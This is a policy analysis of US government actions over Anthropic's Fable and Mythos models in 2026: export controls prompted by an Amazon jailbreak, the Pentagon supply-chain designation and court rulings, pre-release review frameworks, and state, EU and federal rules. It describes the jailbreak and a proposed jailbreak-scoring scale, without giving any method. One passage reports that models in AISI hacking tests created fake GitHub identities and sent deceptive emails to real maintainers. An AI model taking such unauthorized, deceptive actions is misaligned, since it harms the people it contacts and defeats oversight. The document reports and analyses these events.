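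Anthropic ran those tests in its own defense, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls.

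Officials were more concerned with the abilities behind the safeguards. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can produce the same output as a jailbroken Fable, because even a better jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would unlock a weaker model.

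Much of this argument came from Anthropic itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company had judged Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release publicly. If users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the public would have access to roughly the model that Anthropic had withheld.

Both arguments can be correct, since Anthropic was describing what Amazon's researchers obtained and officials were worried about what someone else might obtain later. But a minor jailbreak is weak evidence that a serious one is coming. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so someone would probably have found one in Fable whether or not a universal jailbreak was possible. Suppose officials had put the chance of a universal jailbreak at 10% on June 9. The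 discovery of a narrow jailbreak, which was nearly certain anyway, should have left their estimate close to 10% on June 12. If 10% was too high for a public release, it was also too high on June 9, when nobody in the government stopped the launch.

The officials' best reply is that Jassy was describing the jailbreak only two days after the launch, which might mean that the safeguards were weaker than months of preparation had suggested. How much weaker depends on how far Amazon got past them. Anthropic says the method unlocked only requests that are probably harmless and that it blocks out of caution.

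The settlement does not fit the officials' account of the danger very well either. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding work. Other methods may still work, including the universal jailbreak that Anthropic itself expects. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing for joint research. In mid-June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that the answer might be an "attitude fix". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had had to do to satisfy officials. The new cooperation probably mattered at least as much as the new classifier.

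Amazon's finding also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos had fewer safeguards by design and was protected by limiting access to a few organizations. The concern was which organizations had access, and the government's terms in late June fit that concern. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government cleared Mythos first, for more than 100 US companies and agencies. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for several more days because it was meant for everyone.

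No agreed scale existed for how bad a jailbreak has to be before a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond tools that are already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
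- How easily can other people find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would get a low score on the first question. A shared scale would have given both sides something more definite to argue about on June 12. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models or access to them, and Anthropic has not published a score above which a developer would have to withdraw a model.

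### Export law and access to a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Most of these can be exported without a license. But if the department sees an unacceptable risk in a particular trade, it can privately inform one company that it needs a license for that trade, effective immediately. The department does not have to publish the letter or ask for comments first, as it would for an ordinary regulation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

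In practice, the license requirement had the same effect on Fable as a ban, even though Anthropic could apply for a license. The letter required an "individually-validated license", according to the Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times (2026), and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic had to stop offering the model before disputing the requirement.

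The order also applied to people inside the United States, under the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents but covers an Anthropic engineer on a work visa. Rozenshtein warned that the controls could therefore lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

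The department sent such letters routinely, but no known letter had been this broad. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that in the chip cases, the department had usually named particular customers or uses, most often in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied the second to every foreign person in every country, including Canadians, a use Mayer Brown calls "without precedent".

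The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A user in Paris sent a prompt and got an answer back. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. The House of Representatives apparently agreed, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export law to some kinds of remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

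Two arguments favor the government. First, Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. He wrote that on June 15, before the text of the letter was public, and thought the order at least plausible on its face. The letter, which Bloomberg published the next day, required a license for the models and did not mention particular answers. The second argument is that a rival can gradually acquire the technology by training its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that people can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from the finished version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished version as a deemed export. It argues that the possibility of copying a model through its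 answers should not make access to the model a deemed export either.

This reply is convincing for a user with a few hundred questions, but less so for a laboratory with thousands of accounts. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers extract its models' abilities this way. A narrower order against such laboratories would have been easier to defend. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the actual letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

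Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks for the evidence behind the order, whether other available models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. It also asks whether the department had gone through the public notice and consultation that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. A developer would need answers to roughly these questions to know whether its own next model was at risk. Lutnick's letter had not explained why the restrictions were necessary.

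On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. A ruling might have supplied some answers, but a week later the department lifted the controls, which left little for a court to overturn. The department did not give up the power it had claimed. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick reserved the right to change the license terms if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

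In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had argued for much the same thing in an essay that month. The company's complaint was that officials had not told it the test, shown it the evidence in writing or given it a realistic chance to respond. On the public record, that complaint is mostly justified. Officials talked to Anthropic for hours on June 12 before they sent the letter, but by the company's account they offered only verbal evidence of the flaw.

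### Allies without access

Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days. Foreign companies that were using the model to repair their own software also lost access, though they had no part in the dispute. Attackers relying on other models were not affected. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that "criminals don't care" whether the law lets them export something.

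The partial clearance of June 26 did not help these defenders, because every organization on the list was American. Approved companies could give their foreign employees access, so a French engineer at an approved US bank could use Mythos even though French banks could not. By July 1 Anthropic was working with the government to restore international partners' access. A European Commission spokesperson said that the EU was still in talks about Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

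European politicians responded by calling for European AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who disagree on most other issues. Building a rival frontier model would take Europe years, but companies could switch to existing models immediately. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reports that when Fable became unavailable, companies with half-finished automated work rushed to replace it, some with cheaper Chinese models. If the controls were meant to preserve an American advantage in AI, the switch to Chinese models worked against that aim, though eighteen days was probably too short to change many companies' habits permanently.

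Chatham House also objects that shutting out foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence about what these models can do. AISI in London had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order against all foreigners applied to it just as it did to a hostile intelligence service. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set such controls so that countries could apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

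### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits

In the dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the government wanted Anthropic to impose fewer restrictions. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small site's summary of the later court opinion, Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, meaning a product that could endanger the systems it goes into. Three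 days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Wingrove and Metz date the designation to March, when Hegseth made the formal determination. Just Security dates it to February, probably because the public break came then.

No American company had received such a designation before. The designation also had a wider effect than cancelling a contract, because it stopped other companies from using Claude in their work for the department.

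The department and Anthropic disagreed about who decides how a model is used once a customer has it. Nobody claimed that Claude had passed a capability threshold that made it too dangerous for the armed forces to have. The department has a reasonable case that an elected government, under laws passed by Congress, should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that soldiers cannot stop to consult a supplier's terms. Anthropic can answer that a company may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it thinks dangerous, and that the law may permit such a purpose only because it was written before the technology existed.

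Those arguments concern whether the department should buy Claude, and do not by themselves justify calling its maker a security risk. At a court hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A better argument for the designation is that the developer keeps some control over the product. A company that can change how a model behaves could, in principle, make it refuse an order in the middle of an operation.

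But every developer of a hosted model has that ability. In June the Commerce Department insisted that Anthropic use it, and within three weeks the company had changed what Fable would do for users everywhere. The two departments' positions are consistent only on the principle that the government decides how a developer uses its control, whether to tighten a model or loosen it. Even then, the designation seems odd given that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, continues to use Mythos.

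Some people suspected that the June order continued this quarrel, and Hegseth encouraged them by celebrating the order. Rozenshtein quotes him as writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The Pentagon also had a say in Fable's return. Axios reported in late June that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree, although other agencies had already decided that the model was safe to restore. But a White House official called the Pentagon fight "completely unrelated". OpenAI, which was on good terms with the administration, also limited its GPT-5.6 models that month at the government's request, so pure revenge is unlikely. Officials might nevertheless have given more than 90 minutes to a company they trusted.

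### Conflicting court rulings

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the two kinds of designation are challenged in different courts. A company can challenge a designation under Section 3252, part of the law on the armed forces, in an ordinary federal court, as Anthropic did in California. It must challenge a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

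| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | Section 3252 | Blocks the designation while the case continues |
| April 8 | D.C. appeals court | 2018 act | Refuses to pause the designation |
| Late August | California district court | Section 3252 | Rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | D.C. appeals court | 2018 act | Upholds the designation, 2 to 1 |

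Judge Rita Lin criticized the Pentagon in her 43-page ruling in March, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Two weeks later, the appeals judges in Washington viewed the dispute quite differently. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and promised to hear the case quickly. But they described that harm as financial and fairly contained, and they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in MeriTalk).

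Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the August ruling on August 28 and said the government was expected to appeal. Within days, the Defense Department told the appeals court in a filing that the California ruling had no bearing on the other case. It argued that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

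The appeals court ruled against Anthropic on September 25. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk of the kind the 2018 act covers. Judge Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* also report the result. The department's 180-day period for removing Claude had ended on September 2, so Anthropic had already suffered much of the harm before the ruling.

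The rulings do not formally contradict each other, since each concerns a separate designation under a separate law, but they are hard to reconcile. Anthropic has argued that the government is shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration. If that explains the designation that the California court rejected, a second one by the same secretary in the same dispute deserves some suspicion. The appeals court instead gave great weight to the department's judgment about its own security. Despite Anthropic's win in California, the designation under the 2018 act still keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' defense work.

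CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, calls the decision troubling because it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. The association represents companies that sell to the government, but its concern is fair. A supplier can check whether a hostile state owns part of its business more easily than it can predict whether a future secretary will dislike a clause in its contract.

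On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The dates give this some support. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received a first notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after it had gone to court.

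By November 20, the full court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would. The prediction relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

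Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain much government business. On June 5, a week before the Fable order, a national security directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House. If agencies follow it, a developer that keeps limits like Anthropic's can lose its contracts without being called a security risk.

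## Government review of models before release

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. It set up a voluntary review that gives the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking. The order gives officials no power to block a release, but critics on the left and the right still describe the result as a licensing system.

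### The text of the June order

Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model exceeds it, but the NSA has the decisive role either way.

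The finding does not oblige a developer to do anything. Under section 3(b), the developer may:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30-day period comes before the partners get the model, and the public usually gets it later than they do. The total delay before public release can therefore exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to its partners 13 days before releasing it to the public. With a full government review first, the public would have waited 43 days, about a quarter of the half-year by which open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. An earlier draft of the order allowed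 90 days for review, which would have made the wait 103 days. Many news reports describe the 30 days as a period before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and so leave out the partners' earlier access.

The order does not specify what happens on day 30. It sets no standard a model must meet and requires no safeguards, so a company could be told that its model was alarming and release it anyway. The government gains information, time to repair its own systems, and a say in who gets the model next, whereas Anthropic had chosen its Mythos partners largely by itself. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software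 flaws and the distribution of patches. These provisions address two weaknesses of Project Glasswing, which reached few small organizations and found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them.

Supporters who call the scheme voluntary cite section 3(c), which rules out reading "this section" as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That is narrower than a ban on licensing, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those laws, export law, when it acted against Anthropic by letter. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the order and the letter "a stark contradiction". They do conflict as policy, but the letter did not violate section 3(c). Even if it had, a developer could not have sued over the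 violation, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not reveal the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order classifies the hacking test but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

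Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies also attended, but a source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who may read it.

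Most of the public information comes from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials reportedly want to review models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials will run the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees have limited access to it.

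The limit on employees is the most surprising of these terms because it would restrict internal deployment, which most rules about release ignore. If developers submit only nearly finished models, the limit would come late, because their staff and agents may already have used the models for weeks, as Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview. The order allows a developer to consult the government about a model still under development, so officials could have asked to see models sooner.

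### Open-weight models and smaller developers

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open-weight models once their developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on companies that want to be on good terms with Washington.

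That is a fair reason not to expect Chinese developers to volunteer, but it does not explain leaving American open models out of pre-release review, as the framework appears to do. Nobody can recall published weights, so the month before release is the only time when reviewing an open model could prevent harm.

Open-model developers have mixed feelings about the omission. They avoid a delay, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that Chinese open-model companies might also benefit. But some of them fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and they don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that officials mostly left open-source developers out of the preview.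 The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the one about exclusion, because a small company cannot plan for a threshold it has never seen, while its largest competitors commented on the draft.

The public also cannot tell which models have been through the process, because there is no public list of the models the NSA has found to be covered or of those it has examined and cleared. Before the framework existed, the government worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google later took part in the voluntary process with Gemini 4 Argon.

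### Whether the review is really voluntary

The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for calling the system a license in disguise. On June 26, two weeks after the export letter to Anthropic, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it not to launch more widely yet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider release, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. Officials thus influenced when a leading model launched before they had finished writing the procedure for doing so.

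The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI learned from what had happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, likewise told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". A company that declines a review risks an order like the one against Fable, and most companies would rather delay a launch than withdraw a product afterward.

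Even so, one forced withdrawal and one granted request are a small sample. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it was on good terms with the administration and had its own reasons for caution. A better test would be a developer that declined the review and released its model without punishment. If that has happened, neither the developer nor the government has made it public.

### What a hacking test leaves out

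The NSA is well placed to judge hacking ability, and a leading general model that is good at hacking is usually good at other things too. A threshold based on hacking ability may therefore cover most of the strongest general models, including some whose greatest danger is something other than hacking.

The review will not reliably catch specialized models. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind High in biology and chemistry, but a model built to help drug researchers could be poor at hacking and so fall outside the review. The review could also miss a model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at breaking into networks, though this is less likely because both skills involve a lot of programming.

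A test of ability also shows little about what a model does without being asked. In July 2026, according to Nolan, AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations while testing two models' hacking skills. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. AISI had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it counted the 19 actions as a few connected behaviors. Two models with the same score on a hacking test could differ greatly in how often they take unauthorized actions, but a threshold based on that score would treat them alike.

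Secrecy has some value in a test like this, because developers could train on the questions if they knew them, and published questions might show foreign intelligence services what the NSA finds difficult. Neither risk is a reason to withhold a general description of the threshold. OpenAI publishes the definition of its own High level for hacking, and reading that definition doesn't help anyone cheat on a test.

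The NSA also has an interest in the outcome because it reportedly uses such models for attack as well as defense. Under the framework, it may get the best new hacking models up to 30 days before the companies that must defend against them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Nolan that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is the obvious candidate, but the order gives its parent institute only a consulting role.

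### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed a short safety agreement. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

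1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

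The Accord covers more than the June order. It includes biology and chemistry, and it applies during training. Under the Accord, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. But it gives nobody outside a company the power to delay a release, and the outside auditor reports to the company's board.

It also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

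Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's problem was mainly a failure to act on dangers that people inside the company had noticed. The fourth layer is meant to fix this, and it depends on directors being willing to overrule managers while the company is racing five other signatories.

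### Laws in California, New York and Europe

Companies that ignore the Accord risk only embarrassment, but three US states and the European Union have enforceable rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois together because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| Law | Can an authority stop a release? | Is internal deployment covered? |
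|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but the state can demand reports and seek fines | Yes, through risk management and reports to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, but the state can demand reports and seek fines | Yes, in much the same way |
| EU AI Act | Yes, though developers need no approval beforehand | Unclear for models used only inside the company |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state therefore receives some information about models that no customer has used, but it cannot block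 their release.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

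The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask for information, run its own evaluation, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to start on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties.

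Duties under the EU's AI Act generally begin when a company places a model on the European market, so it is unclear whether they cover models used only internally. The act's preamble exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. A developer that used such a model only in its California offices could argue that it had not placed the model on the European market.

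Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also fall outside the state laws' definition of a frontier model, because California and New York both count only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU's lower threshold is much more likely to include them.

### Proposals for mandatory vetting

Several proposals would require developers to have a model tested before release. They disagree about what should happen if it fails.

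Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to airplanes, which a regulator can ground. Anthropic proposes that every model above a compute threshold undergo outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release only if the model posed unacceptable risks in those four areas, and there would be protections against political favoritism. A government agency could do the testing, or officials could authorize and inspect private testers.

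OpenAI's plan, also from June, makes testing by CAISI mandatory but gives the center no power to block a release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the plan, Khan (2026) adds that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan's main criticism is that much of what the plan requires does not exist yet. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and no established group of qualified auditors. The same is true of Anthropic's plan, which relies on tests of similar dangers and attaches a heavier penalty to the result.

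In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. Sexton considers two possible reviewers. CAISI could handle classified information more easily, but it would give the White House direct influence over releases. Licensed private auditors would be less exposed to political influence, but the developers they audit would pay them, so they could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

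Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), borrows from nuclear and laboratory safety. Government agencies and national laboratories would publish a scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards. Independent examiners would work permanently inside the companies, so they could see a model during training, unlike a reviewer who arrives a month before launch. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) similarly argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

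### Delay, political misuse and large firms

Delay is the easiest objection to quantify. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose each releases a major model every two months and a review team needs 30 days per model. Developers would then release 30 models a year, and one team could review about 12. If developers had to wait for the review to finish, the queue would grow by about 18 models a year. If they could release after a deadline, as under OpenAI's plan, about 18 models a year would reach the public without a finished review. Three teams could review about 36 models a year, enough to cover all 30.

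More funding is therefore part of the solution. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which would allow $500,000 for each of those 30 models if CAISI did nothing else. He wants at least $100 million a year, or about $3.3 million per model. That budget would be trivial compared with what developers spend, but Congress has to provide it before the requirement begins.

More money would not solve every problem with testing. Just Security notes that the comparison with drug approval is imperfect, because a drug is a fixed compound, while a model behaves differently after further training or when it connects to new systems. A review before release therefore covers only the model as it was when tested. Sexton proposes continuing to evaluate models after release, which is sensible but adds to the work of an agency already short of staff.

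Political misuse is harder to prevent. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that delays one company's release to help a rival in which the president's family has invested. No one has reported either happening. The center still thinks a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

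Those limits address much of the objection. Sexton argues that the government already has a veto over releases in practice, so the alternative to a formal process is more decisions like the one about Fable, which began with a phone call. A law with published tests, written reasons and a right of appeal would make favoritism easier to detect. It would also make the veto permanent, and a future administration could appoint reviewers who stretched the definition of danger. A narrow list of risks, as Anthropic proposes, is therefore better than a general instruction to keep models safe.

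Vetting could also protect large companies from competition. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it is about to become a serious rival. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford these checks, which is one reason to be careful with proposals they have written. The effect depends on which models need testing and who pays for it. If the government paid and only models near the frontier needed testing, a startup would lose a few weeks. It would already have spent heavily on computing, so the review might be among its smaller expenses. The greater risk is that CAISI develops its methods jointly with the biggest developers, as OpenAI suggests, and the tests suit the way those companies already work.

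### Federal bills

Congress had several competing proposals by late November 2026 and had enacted none of them.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Stage | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Great American AI Act | House discussion draft | No required decision before release |
| June 25 | Bill to put CAISI into law | Approved by House Science Committee | None, as it deals with the center itself |
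| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Homeland Security can order a shutdown in some emergencies |
| September | Senate draft | Under negotiation | Government can block unsafe models |
| November 19 | SAFE AI Act | Outline, with no bill text yet | Government can stop a model that poses serious and immediate danger |

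The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the most developed plan for emergencies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its requirements vary with the size of the developer, which should reduce the burden on startups. A licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe before it is released. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public if no auditor had reported a risk.

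Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsors the kill switch bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such emergency powers are useful only if officials recognize the emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a small risk-management site, rightly argues that a law should specify what evidence justifies a shutdown and that someone should test the procedure in advance. The Fable episode supports this, since officials and Anthropic could not agree on how serious a jailbreak had to be.

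The main obstacle to a federal law is its effect on state laws. The June draft would override state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the override could cover all three frontier laws. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on developers, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state rules before federal testing works, neither will apply for a period. California's incident reports already exist, and a federal replacement might take years.

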